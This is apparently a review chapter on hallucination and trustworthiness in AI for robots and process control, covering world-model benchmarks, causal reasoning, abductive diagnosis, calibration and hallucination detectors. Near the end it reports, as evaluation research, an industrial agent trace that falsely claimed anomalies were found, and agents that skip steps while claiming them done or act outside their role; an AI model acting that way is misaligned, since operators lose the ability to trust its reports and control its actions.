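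A robot that asks too many questions would defeat its purpose. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) gave the model worked explanations of similar past cases before it chose, to help it tell vague requests from unsafe ones. They reported that the robot asked fewer unnecessary questions when they combined this method with conformal prediction.

### The case for world models

The verifiers in LLM-Modulo and SafePilot need someone to write down what each action does, which is manageable for blocks and valves but very hard for towels, liquids and fruit. A world model learns these effects from data instead. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found a company that works on such models, believes a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building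 'physical AI'* (2026).

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model. The agent considers several sequences of actions, and the model predicts the state of the world after each one. A cost function, which can include fixed penalties for danger, rates the predicted states. The agent performs the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. The model predicts an abstract summary of the scene rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Such an agent would avoid putting knives in a bare cabinet because it predicted a bad outcome, even if no one had written a rule about knives.

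In talks, LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model generates one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong and the model cannot recover, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *e* = 0.01 and 200 tokens, that is 13%. The calculation is right, but its assumptions are doubtful because errors are not independent and a model can correct mistakes, particularly if it runs code or checks camera images while answering.

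Recent robot results don't clearly favour either side. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite work in which Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the best purpose-built robot models at manipulating objects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such models are a dead end for robotics. But Artificial Analysis' humanoid failed almost completely with dishes and laundry, which need the kind of physical prediction that LeCun has in mind. The encoder V-JEPA2-G, which follows his approach, barely distinguished possible from impossible events in the tests described earlier, so learning from video has not yet reliably produced an understanding of physics either.

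### Imaginary successes

A world model can also hallucinate, and a plan based on its predictions will inherit the error. WorldOracle, a benchmark that the Chinese robot maker AgiBot released in October 2026 with researchers from NVIDIA and several universities, tests for such hallucinations. Each world model receives the real starting scene and the commands that a robot carried out, and generates a video of what should happen. The benchmark then compares this video with a recording of the real event.

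The recordings deliberately include failures. Perfect demonstrations could not expose a model that always predicts success. According to 金融界's *智元联合英伟达等机构研究人员发布动作驱动世界模型评测平台WorldOracle* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 335 recordings cover tasks such as picking up fruit, hanging towels and pouring water, and about 40% of the interactions are failed or clumsy.

In one test case from *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O’Shei, 2026), a robot arm reached for a piece of fruit and never touched it, but the world model's video showed the gripper lifting the fruit. The seven models in the benchmark regularly made errors of this kind, following the arm well but losing track of the object. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, for example, scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling.

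The arm's path is easy to predict because the commands determine it. Predicting whether the fruit moves is harder because that depends on a few millimetres of contact. O'Shei suggests that the models rely on what they saw in training, where a gripper that closes near an object nearly always lifts it. Models made the same mistake in PriorPair when they reported that dominoes had fallen after the ball missed them. The explanation is plausible, but these scores can't show how strong the bias is because they measure how well the images match, not how often the models showed a failed grasp as a success.

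Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model wrongly shows a fruit in the gripper, the fruit will still be there in the next prediction. Cosmos 3 scored 53.99 for how well its video matched the recording over the first 30 seconds, and 26.60 over complete sequences. DreamDojo fell from 50.56 to 27.08, and GE-Sim 2.0 fell only from 73.86 to 63.33. But AgiBot makes the GE-Sim models and the recordings come from its robot, so GE-Sim 2.0 may have had an advantage. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors seems to apply to these world models at least as well as to language models, though they generate video, which his own design would not do.

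*RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns against taking realistic video as a sign of correct physics. This matters most when developers use a world model to choose between control programs or to train them. If the model shows missed grasps as successful, an imprecise program will score too high, and training inside the model could teach the robot to grasp imprecisely.

A robot can limit the effect of a wrong prediction by checking its sensors after it acts. Many grippers measure how far their fingers have closed, and fingers that have closed completely are holding nothing. If the fingers have closed completely but the world model predicts that the robot is holding the fruit, the software should cancel the next step and have the robot look again.

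## Causal models and false explanations

A language model that diagnoses a machine can report every sensor reading correctly and still name the wrong cause. For example, if a robot reaches for a piece of fruit and its gripper closes completely, it has missed the fruit, but that reading doesn't show whether the camera misjudged the distance or the fruit rolled away. Checking the model's claims against the readings won't catch a wrong explanation that fits them.

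*An Information-Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (Galitsky and Rybalov, 2025) looks at explanations that are too easy. In its example, someone has an attack of gout after walking in cold water, and a language model explains that the cold made uric acid crystallise, which set off the attack. The walk and the attack both happened, but cold alone does not bring on gout, so the only false claim is that the walk caused the attack. When a model explains a machine fault, the causal claim also matters most to the operator, because a repair works only if it removes the real cause.

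### A pump with two symptoms

Suppose a pump runs under high load half the time. Under high load, it vibrates with probability 0.8 and overheats with probability 0.6. Under low load, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. At any given load the two symptoms are independent, so a vibrating pump is no more likely to overheat than a smooth one. A typical 1,000 hours would look like this:

| Load | Vibration | Hours | Hours with overheating | Share overheating |
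|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| High | No | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Low | Yes | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Low | No | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The pump overheats in 250 of the 500 hours with vibration (50%) and in 100 of the 500 hours without it (20%). A language model given only the vibration and temperature readings could easily conclude that vibration overheats the pump, perhaps through friction, and recommend rubber mounts. That diagnosis fits all the readings. But if an engineer damps the vibration, the load will still be high half the time, and the pump will overheat in 35% of hours, as often as before.

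A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow points from a cause to its direct effect. The graph for this pump is

vibration ← load → overheating.

Load is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known real example, in which countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.791. The paper presents one set of equations in which chocolate produces laureates and another in which a hidden factor, such as national wealth, causes both. Both sets fit the data reasonably well, though hardly anyone would believe the first.

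### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Association questions are about what we can infer from one observation about another. Intervention questions are about what happens if someone sets a variable from outside. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

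For the pump, association and intervention give different answers to what sounds like the same question. If an engineer finds the pump running smoothly, the chance that it is overheating is

P(overheating | no vibration) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

If the engineer has damped the vibration, the chance is

P(overheating | do(no vibration)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35,

where "do" marks an intervention. The 0.6 and 0.1 are the same in both lines, and only the weights on high and low load differ. A pump that happens to run smoothly is probably under low load, so low load gets a weight of 0.8. A damped pump runs smoothly at any load, so its smoothness is no evidence about the load, and each level keeps its ordinary weight of 0.5. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrow from load to vibration.

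Answering a counterfactual question takes more than the graph. Suppose the pump overheated yesterday at high load, and an investigator asks whether it would have overheated at low load. The 10% in the table is the rate for low-load hours in general, but yesterday's hour may have been unusual. If whatever overheats the pump at low load, such as a hot afternoon, would also overheat it at high load, then in 10 of every 60 hours when it overheats at high load, it would also have overheated at low load, and the answer is 17%. If the two loads cause overheating on entirely different occasions, the answer is 0%. Both assumptions fit the graph and every number in the table.

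Zečević and colleagues explain that a causal graph is enough to answer questions about interventions, but counterfactuals also require the equations that determine each variable's value. An accident report could therefore state that a lower load would probably have prevented the overheating, since the chance is at least 83%, but it could not state this as a certainty.

### Training models to write the graph

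*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CDCR-SFT, a method that trains language models to write down a causal graph and reason over it before they answer. To write the graph, the model lists the variables with a short description of each, then gives the arrows into and out of every variable.

The training examples derive from CLadder, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues with questions at all three of Pearl's levels. One CLadder question describes a husband who affects both his wife and the alarm clock, and a wife who also affects the alarm clock. The alarm rings with these probabilities:

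| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Husband doesn't set it** | 8% | 54% |
| **Husband sets it** | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when her husband hasn't, and 24% of the time when he has. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his influence on his wife. To answer, we keep the wife's behaviour as it is when he does nothing and change only his own action:

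0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32.

The result is positive, so the answer is yes. (CLadder's own solution, as the paper prints it, has the wrong terms in this sum but the right result.)

Li and colleagues gave CLadder's questions and formal solutions to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out the graphs and explanations. They allowed up to 15 attempts and kept an example if its final yes or no was correct. This filter would let through a faulty explanation that happened to end with the right answer. They then expanded roughly 6,400 examples to 25,368 by reordering the variables and arrows.

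They trained four small models and compared each with the best of five prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning several times and taking the most common answer. They also trained a version of each model on the same questions with only the final answers. The table gives accuracy on CLadder and HaluEval, a test of recognising hallucinations in text.

| Model | CLadder: best prompting | CLadder: answers only | CLadder: CDCR-SFT | HaluEval: best prompting | HaluEval: answers only | HaluEval: CDCR-SFT |
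|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.88% | 87.25% | 95.33% | 51.73% | 44.97% | 54.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.29% | 74.87% | 92.44% | 48.33% | 43.67% | 48.53% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.26% | 69.57% | 72.51% | 47.00% | 42.10% | 50.40% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.60% | 67.58% | 92.76% | 46.87% | 49.10% | 51.73% |

Llama's 95.33% is slightly above the 94.8% that earlier work reported for people. Its largest gain was on counterfactual questions, from 65.31% to 93.06%.

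The CLadder results show that small models can learn this kind of problem, but they are weak evidence about diagnosis. The training and test stories don't overlap, but the questions all come from one benchmark and follow the same patterns. For Llama, training on the answers alone produced 14 of the 22 points gained. The graphs seem to have mattered much more for the DeepSeek and Mistral models. However, the answers-only training removed the written reasoning as well as the graph, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of drawing a graph from that of working through the problem in writing.

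A more basic limitation is that CLadder's questions include the causal graph. The alarm question lists who affects whom and rules out other factors, so the model only has to turn sentences into arrows and do the arithmetic. Today's leading models could probably do this without special training. An operator who asks why a pump overheats doesn't provide the causal relationships, so the model has to find the right arrows itself, which is most of the task.

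The gain on HaluEval is small, at 0.2 to 4.9 points over the best prompting method. The paper also reports a gain of over 11 points for Llama, but that is relative to a weaker prompting method. The best score, 54.93%, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible verdicts. HaluEval consists of dialogues, questions and summaries, so even a large gain would not show that a model had become better at diagnosing machines.

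The test closest to physical reasoning was WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a process described in a paragraph, such as the life cycle of a frog. Llama's score rose from 52.36% to 55.66%, a gain within the 7-point margin of error for a test of only 212 questions.

In one WIQA answer that Li and colleagues present as a success, the model correctly concludes that there will be fewer frogs if adults stop laying eggs. In its graph, the only arrow into the frog population comes from tadpole development, but in its explanation the population also depends directly on tadpole survival. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the graph is correct, or even that the model used it.

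### Looking for a rival explanation

Engineers usually reason from symptoms back to a cause, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. If the lawn is wet and rain would make it wet, then it may have rained. But a sprinkler would explain the wet lawn equally well, so the reliability of an abductive conclusion depends on how thoroughly the reasoner has looked for other explanations.

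*Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control* (Galitsky and Rybalov, 2026) treats a false diagnosis as a failure of abduction. In its framework, a language model proposes an explanation for a fault, and a logic program tests it. The framework then generates rival explanations to see whether one defeats the original, a step called counter-abduction.

The logical part is abductive logic programming. An engineer supplies rules about the plant (*P*), a list of hypotheses that the program may assume, and constraints that must always hold (*IC*), such as conservation of mass. Galitsky (2025), in *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning*, gives the three conditions that a set of hypotheses Δ must meet to explain an observation *G*:

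- *P* ∪ Δ ⊨ *G*: the rules and hypotheses together imply the observation.
- *P* ∪ Δ ⊨ *IC*: they also satisfy the constraints.
- *P* ∪ Δ is consistent: they do not contradict each other.

*Anomalies and Diagnosis*, which documents simulated faults in a process plant, lists the typical signs of a leak as lower pressure downstream, lower flow, falling tank levels and a mismatch between inflow and outflow. Suppose a pump moves water through a pipe with a flow meter at each end. Both meters normally read 10 m³ per hour. Now the upstream meter still reads 10, the downstream meter reads 7, and the downstream pressure has dropped. A language model's explanation is that something is restricting the pump.

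This diagnosis is attractive because a restricted pump would reduce both flow and pressure. But it would reduce the flow at both meters. If 10 m³ enters the pipe each hour and 7 m³ leaves it, the rest must be going somewhere else, so the restriction violates conservation of mass unless a meter is wrong. The program therefore compares it with its rivals:

| Hypothesis | Upstream meter reads 10 | Downstream meter reads 7 | Downstream pressure is low | Faults assumed |
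|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted pump | Contradicts it | Explains it | Explains it | 1 |
| Faulty downstream meter | Fits | Explains it | Doesn't explain it | 1 |
| Leak between the meters | Fits | Explains it | Explains it | 1 |
| Restricted pump and stuck upstream meter | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it | 2 |

A residual check would also have found the missing 3 m³. Abduction adds a search for causes that would account for it.

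Either a leak or a restriction combined with a stuck meter would explain all the observations. Abductive programs usually prefer the hypothesis that assumes less, here the leak. This is a sensible default, but two faults sometimes occur together, so it is better to use the probabilities of the faults as well. If a leak is present on 1 day in 1,000, a restriction on 1 in 100 and a stuck meter on 1 in 100, a restriction and a stuck meter will coincide by chance on 1 day in 10,000. The leak is then ten times as likely. If restrictions and stuck meters were each present on 1 day in 10 instead, the two-fault explanation would be ten times as likely as the leak.

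Galitsky gives a similar example with a computer that won't start. A faulty power supply is the most likely cause, but it makes sense to check the cable first because that takes almost no effort.

The framework of Galitsky and Rybalov also weights competing explanations by the structure of operators' notes and alarm logs, so that main statements count for more than side remarks. The 2025 companion paper gives a formula for such weights, in which the cost of an explanation is

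Σ (1 − *w*) × penalty,

summed over its hypotheses. The weight *w* is 1 for a hypothesis from a main clause and less for one from a subordinate clause. The penalty is higher if a hypothesis conflicts with known facts. Suppose an operator writes "the pump is blocked, although the meters disagree". The blocked pump comes from the main clause, so *w* is 1 and its cost is zero, however large the penalty. A hard constraint could still exclude it, but softer evidence against it would no longer count. A confident but mistaken operator could therefore make the diagnosis worse.

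Galitsky and Rybalov tested their framework on 500 process-control scenarios with faults such as restricted pumps, sticking valves, fouling and runaway reactors. They report that abduction and counter-abduction substantially reduced hallucinated explanations, most clearly in "easy-but-wrong" cases, where an attractive explanation conflicts with the plant's recorded trends. Those are the right cases to test, but the researchers assembled the scenarios themselves and evaluated the explanations, not whether the method helps operators repair a real plant sooner.

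A logic program's results also depend on its rules. Galitsky (2026), in *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, describes an engineer who asked whether a chemical reactor could regulate its own temperature without external control loops. A language model invented an "internal oscillatory catalytic feedback mechanism". The logic program rejected this because a constraint excluded mechanisms that reactor theory doesn't support, and instead found a combination of graded catalyst and heat-conducting inserts. The program would also have rejected a real mechanism if the rules had omitted it.

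Another option is to leave the diagnosis to conventional software and use the language model as an assistant. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, did this without changing the existing diagnostic algorithms. Results varied greatly between models. How reliably a model used the diagnostic tools and how carefully it handled uncertainty mattered more than its size.

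### Causal parrots and robust agents

A language model could supply the causal rules itself if it had learned enough about causes. Zečević and colleagues call language models causal parrots, arguing that they "cannot be causal" and that their correct answers come from repeating causal statements in their training text.

One of their examples is that temperature falls with altitude. A researcher could infer this from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, with suitable assumptions. A language model can get the same fact from an encyclopedia, where someone has already written down the conclusion. It can reproduce a causal statement that people often make by learning correlations between words, even though correlations between measurements don't reveal causes by themselves. A model trained this way will also learn false statements, which would explain why it answers some causal questions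 correctly and others wrongly.

The 2025 paper by Galitsky and Rybalov on explanations that are too easy has a related weakness. Their method treats a hypothesis as simpler if more web pages mention it. A hypothesis found on *f* pages gets a score of −log₂ *f*, where lower means simpler, so a claim on eight times as many pages scores 3 bits lower. The belief that cold water causes gout is common, so this part of the method would favour it.

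*Causal Parrots* gives a good reason not to treat a correct causal answer as proof that a model worked it out. The idea that models repeat causal facts from their training text is only a conjecture, and the experiments that support it used models from 2023 or earlier. Repetition can also be useful. Zečević and colleagues accept that a model can count as causal for a particular question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it learned that answer. Many manuals explain that a heavily loaded pump runs hotter, and a model that repeats this gives an operator what they need. But probably no text states whether a particular pump's vibration is harmless, so a model could not just repeat the answer.

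*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment. The result holds regardless of the agent's training or internal design.

The pump example shows why changed conditions matter. Suppose an inspection is worthwhile if the chance of overheating is above 30%. In normal operation, that chance is 50% when the pump vibrates and 20% when it runs smoothly, so an agent should inspect it only when it vibrates. The agent can make these decisions correctly even if it believes that vibration causes overheating. Then an engineer fits rubber mounts. The pump now always runs smoothly but overheats 35% of the time, so the agent should always inspect it. An agent that relies on the old correlation will never inspect it. To handle this change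 and many others, an agent needs to distinguish what vibration causes from what merely accompanies it.

This theorem does not show that language models make good decisions under all those changes, so it does not show that they have causal models. A long record of correct diagnoses in normal operation would not show this either. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which proves a related result, adds that an agent that optimizes only for immediate reward can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world. A model's written explanation also may not give the right causes, even when its decisions reflect them.

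The parrot argument and the theorem are compatible. If a language model only repeats what it has read, it should eventually fail under some change the text didn't cover. If it never failed, it would have a causal model, which under the theorem could have come from text. The practical test is to change the plant in a way no manual describes and see whether the diagnosis changes correctly.

### When the graph is wrong

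A model that reasons perfectly from the wrong graph will reach the wrong answer. Suppose the plant records only the pump's vibration and temperature. At least three graphs reproduce that record exactly, but they make different predictions about repairs:

| Graph | Overheating if an engineer stops the vibration | Vibration if an engineer stops the overheating |
|---|---|---|
| Load causes both | 35% | 50% |
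| Vibration causes overheating | 20% | 50% |
| Overheating causes vibration | 35% | 38% |

More data of the same kind would make a wrong causal model look more certain without making it more accurate. With 1,000 hours of records, a model in which vibration causes overheating would predict that damping cuts overheating to 20%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. With 100,000 hours, the margin would shrink to about 0.35 points, but the true figure would still be 35%. The margin covers only random variation in the records, not the possibility that an arrow in the model is wrong.

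Recording the load helps. The log would then show that, at each load, the pump overheats equally often with and without vibration. This rules out a direct arrow between the two symptoms, barring an exact coincidence. But the graph

vibration → load → overheating

fits the complete log just as well as the true one. If the plant measures load by the power the motor draws, this graph is even plausible, because a rough, vibrating bearing could make the motor work harder. Damping the vibration would then cut overheating to 20%. Zečević and colleagues cite a general theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that observations alone cannot uniquely determine causal claims unless we add causal assumptions.

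Some errors in a causal graph don't affect the answer to the question being asked. In one CLadder problem, demand affects both the supply and the price of a crop, supply affects the price, and the yield per acre affects supply. Before its special training, Llama-3.1-8B reversed the arrow from yield to supply and omitted the one from demand to price. The question only asked whether a higher price is less likely when supply is high, which can be answered directly from the stated probabilities of 40% when supply has increased and 62.5% when it has fallen. But a farmer who used Llama's graph to predict the effect of better seed would wrongly conclude that a higher yield changes neither supply nor price.

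A written graph lets an engineer check each arrow. If a timetable sets the pump's load in advance, vibration cannot be causing the load, and the engineer can delete that arrow without an experiment. If no such fact settles an arrow, the engineer can run a test, such as damping the vibration for 100 hours of normal operation. The pump should overheat in about 35 of those hours if load causes both the vibration and the overheating, and in about 20 if vibration causes the overheating.

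## How trustworthiness is measured

An engineer can test one diagnosis by damping a pump's vibration for 100 hours. Before relying on a language model every day, an operator also needs to know how it performs over thousands of claims: how often they are wrong, whether the wrong ones are marked as uncertain, whether anything catches the errors, and what harm the remaining errors cause. The error rate depends on how researchers count errors. They need to set a tolerance for physical quantities and choose a sensible denominator. HEAL's hallucination rate, for example, fell whenever a model mentioned more real objects alongside the invented ones.

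The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers these concerns in its AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. Such a system should be valid and reliable, safe, able to withstand attacks and recover from faults, careful with private data, and fair. Its users should be able to understand its output, and someone should answer openly for how it works. Validity and reliability are the base for the rest. For example, a tank assistant that reports the wrong level is no use, even if it is secure and protects the staff's privacy.

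NIST's framework, which is under revision, defines a system as valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so no model is valid in general. A system is reliable if it performs as required for a given time under given conditions. NIST asks for false positive and false negative rates and for realistic test sets, which helps operators decide what to measure, but it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

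Accuracy here means closeness to the true value, so a model that correctly guesses a tank's level counts as accurate. An operator should also record whether the model had evidence for each claim.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out correct. If a model makes 100 claims at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. To cover a range of confidence levels, researchers usually sort the claims into groups with similar confidence and calculate

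calibration error = Σ (*n<sub>g</sub>*/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>*g*</sub> − confidence<sub>*g*</sub>|,

where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of claims in group *g* and *N* is the total. Suppose the same model makes another 100 claims at 60% confidence and 58 are correct. That group has a gap of 2 points, and the overall calibration error is (20 + 2)/2 = 11 points.

Measuring calibration requires large groups of claims, because accuracy in a small group can differ widely from the model's stated confidence by chance. A perfectly calibrated model that makes ten claims at 90% confidence will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. With 100 claims, it will almost never get 70 or fewer right.

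A model can have zero calibration error and still give confidence scores that don't help the operator. If it is right about a tank 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every claim, its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't help the operator tell right claims from wrong ones. Averages can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a model that reads a gauge by camera always states 80% confidence, and is right 95% of the time by day and 65% at night. With equal numbers of day and night readings, its calibration looks perfect, although it is underconfident by day and overconfident at night.

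Fraunhofer IKS, which approaches language models from safety engineering, warns that wrong answers given with high confidence are particularly dangerous in critical settings.

### Coverage and error

If a model's confidence in its claims is useful, an operator can have it abstain when that confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers. The invented figures below are for 1,000 questions about the level in a tank. Each abstention costs 20 units because someone must read the gauge. The last two columns give the total cost if acting on a wrong level costs 500 or 50 units.

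| Model answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost (500 per error) | Total cost (50 per error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100 | 10% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Above 80% confidence | 80% | 35 | 4.4% | 21,500 | 5,750 |
| Above 95% confidence | 50% | 5 | 1% | 12,500 | 10,250 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | Undefined | 20,000 | 20,000 |

A model that always abstains never hallucinates, but it is useless because the operator still has to read every gauge in person. The best threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error does. The model should answer all of the questions if errors do little harm, but only half if they do serious harm. A benchmark that penalises wrong answers, such as AA-Omniscience, combines coverage and error into one number, but the penalty is part of the benchmark rather than set by the operator.

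### Signs of doubt in the model's own output

One way to score a claim's trustworthiness is to use the probability that the model computed for each token. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) give the example of the words "Lionel Messi is a". A model that has read about Messi puts most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, and whichever it picks is likely to be wrong. They scored each sentence by the average −log *p* of its tokens and also by the −log *p* of its least likely token. The second score is better at detecting one doubtful digit in an otherwise predictable sentence.

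Scores that average token probabilities don't show how a model's uncertainty changes over the course of an answer. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) instead gave a small neural network the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every position. The network scored 0.67 on the paper's main measure, where 1 is perfect, while the best method that used only averages scored 0.43. The detector needs only one answer from the model, but it learned from about 60,000 labelled responses, and each language model needs its own detector.

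Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. Even when a model has no uncertainty about the liquid level in a tank, it might assign a probability of 0.5 to "2.1 m" and 0.5 to "210 cm". Methods based on repeated sampling are meant to avoid this problem by comparing the meanings of several answers.

SelfCheckGPT randomly samples 20 more answers to the same question. A language model then checks each sentence of the original answer against each new answer, giving 0 if the new answer supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't. The sentence's score is the average of these values. If 15 of the 20 new answers fail to support "the water is at 14 °C", that sentence scores 0.75. A higher score is meant to indicate a likely hallucination, since details a model invents should tend to vary more between answers than facts it knows.

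Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, which checks a model's sentences against 20 other samples from the same model, on 1,908 sentences from short biographies written by GPT-3. It scored 93.4 out of 100 for ranking inaccurate sentences above accurate ones, compared with 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities. A random ranking would have scored 73.0, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. On a harder test, finding the entirely false sentences in biographies that were not wholly invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2. The checker did better with outside evidence, scoring 65.3 when it used the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples.

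A sentence can give a correct level and an invented temperature. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore compares individual facts across sampled responses, which made hallucinations easier to correct than comparing whole sentences did.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the comparison of samples into a measure of uncertainty. Their method has three steps:

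1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Another model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates the entropy, −Σ *p<sub>c</sub>* ln *p<sub>c</sub>*, where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of group *c*.

In the simplest version, *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in the group. If seven answers put the tank at 2.1 m in various wordings and three put it at 1.4 m, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

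"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

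Farquhar and colleagues also tested how much accuracy improves when a system declines the most doubtful questions. On 150 facts from biographies written by GPT-4, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when the system answered more than 80% of the questions. Below that, asking the model itself was slightly better. So the best detector can depend on how many questions an operator wants the system to answer.

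Grouping answers by meaning can separate answers that should count as the same. One model gave a launch date sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", and the software treated these as different answers and reported that the model was uncertain when it was not. The same problem would arise with "2.1 m" and "2.104 m", so for physical quantities it would be better to group answers that agree within the tolerance.

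Farquhar and colleagues also had the models answer questions from memory, withholding the accompanying passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model that has the gauge reading in its prompt.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. If training taught a model a common misconception, it will probably give the same wrong answer every time, so its semantic entropy will be close to zero.

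Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this blind spot in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of factual questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that every sample repeats |
|---|---|---|
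| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal state) | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, because the method detects variation between answers and the researchers selected errors that had none. The drop for the other methods is more informative, because it shows that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer also tends to give that answer a high probability and to confirm it when asked.

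In two model families with up to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between repeated answers became much rarer as model size increased, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Using a second model helped because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

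When two models receive the same bad sensor reading, the second model is little help, and a second sensor is the better check.

### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong claims and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct ones. Whether an operator can rely on its alarms depends on how often the model is wrong in the first place. If 4% of claims are wrong, then 10,000 claims include 400 wrong ones, of which the detector catches 320. It also flags 96 of the 9,600 correct claims. So 320 of its 416 alarms are correct, or about 77%. In general, the share is

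*sw* / (*sw* + *f*(1 − *w*)),

where *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong claims that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. The same detector gives very different results for other values of *w*:

| Claims that are wrong | Wrong claims caught, per 10,000 | False alarms, per 10,000 | Alarms that are correct | Unflagged claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
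| 73% | 5,840 | 27 | 99.5% | 35% |
| 4% | 320 | 96 | 77% | 0.8% |
| 0.4% | 32 | 100 | 24% | 0.08% |

The first row has the same share of errors as the SelfCheckGPT test. Nearly every alarm is correct, but too many errors go unflagged for the remaining claims to be safe to use. In the last row, the unflagged claims are very reliable, but three out of four alarms are false. Replacing a model with a better one can therefore make its alarms less trustworthy, and an operator who gets used to false alarms may start to ignore them.

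The table also assumes that the detector catches 80% of errors whatever the model. It may catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, since Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors make up a growing share of those that remain as models improve. Published tests seldom resemble the conditions of a working plant. In the collections that Shapiro and colleagues used, about 30% to 95% of the responses were hallucinated. An operator therefore has to recalculate the share of correct alarms from *s*, *f* and the plant's own error rate, rather than take it from such a test.

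### Trajel and its model judge

Agents that work over many steps are harder to score, because a false claim may occur partway through a run even when the final answer looks normal. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) introduced Trajel, a set of 225 complete records, or traces, of agents working on simulated industrial maintenance. Six model configurations answered questions from a list of 42, using separate agents to retrieve sensor data, analyse failure modes, make forecasts and issue work orders.

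In one trace, the agents had to look for anomalies in the flow of cooling water through a chiller. They downloaded the right data and started the anomaly detector, which returned nothing. The last agent then reported that anomalies had been found. Someone who saw only this answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

A person and a language model acting as a judge each checked every trace for five types of hallucination. A trace could contain several.

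| Type | Meaning | Traces marked by a person | Of these, also marked by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skips a required step or claims to have done it | 95 | 78 |
| Factual | Contradicts the data | 65 | 50 |
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | 49 | 33 |
| Logical | The conclusion does not follow | 21 | 4 |
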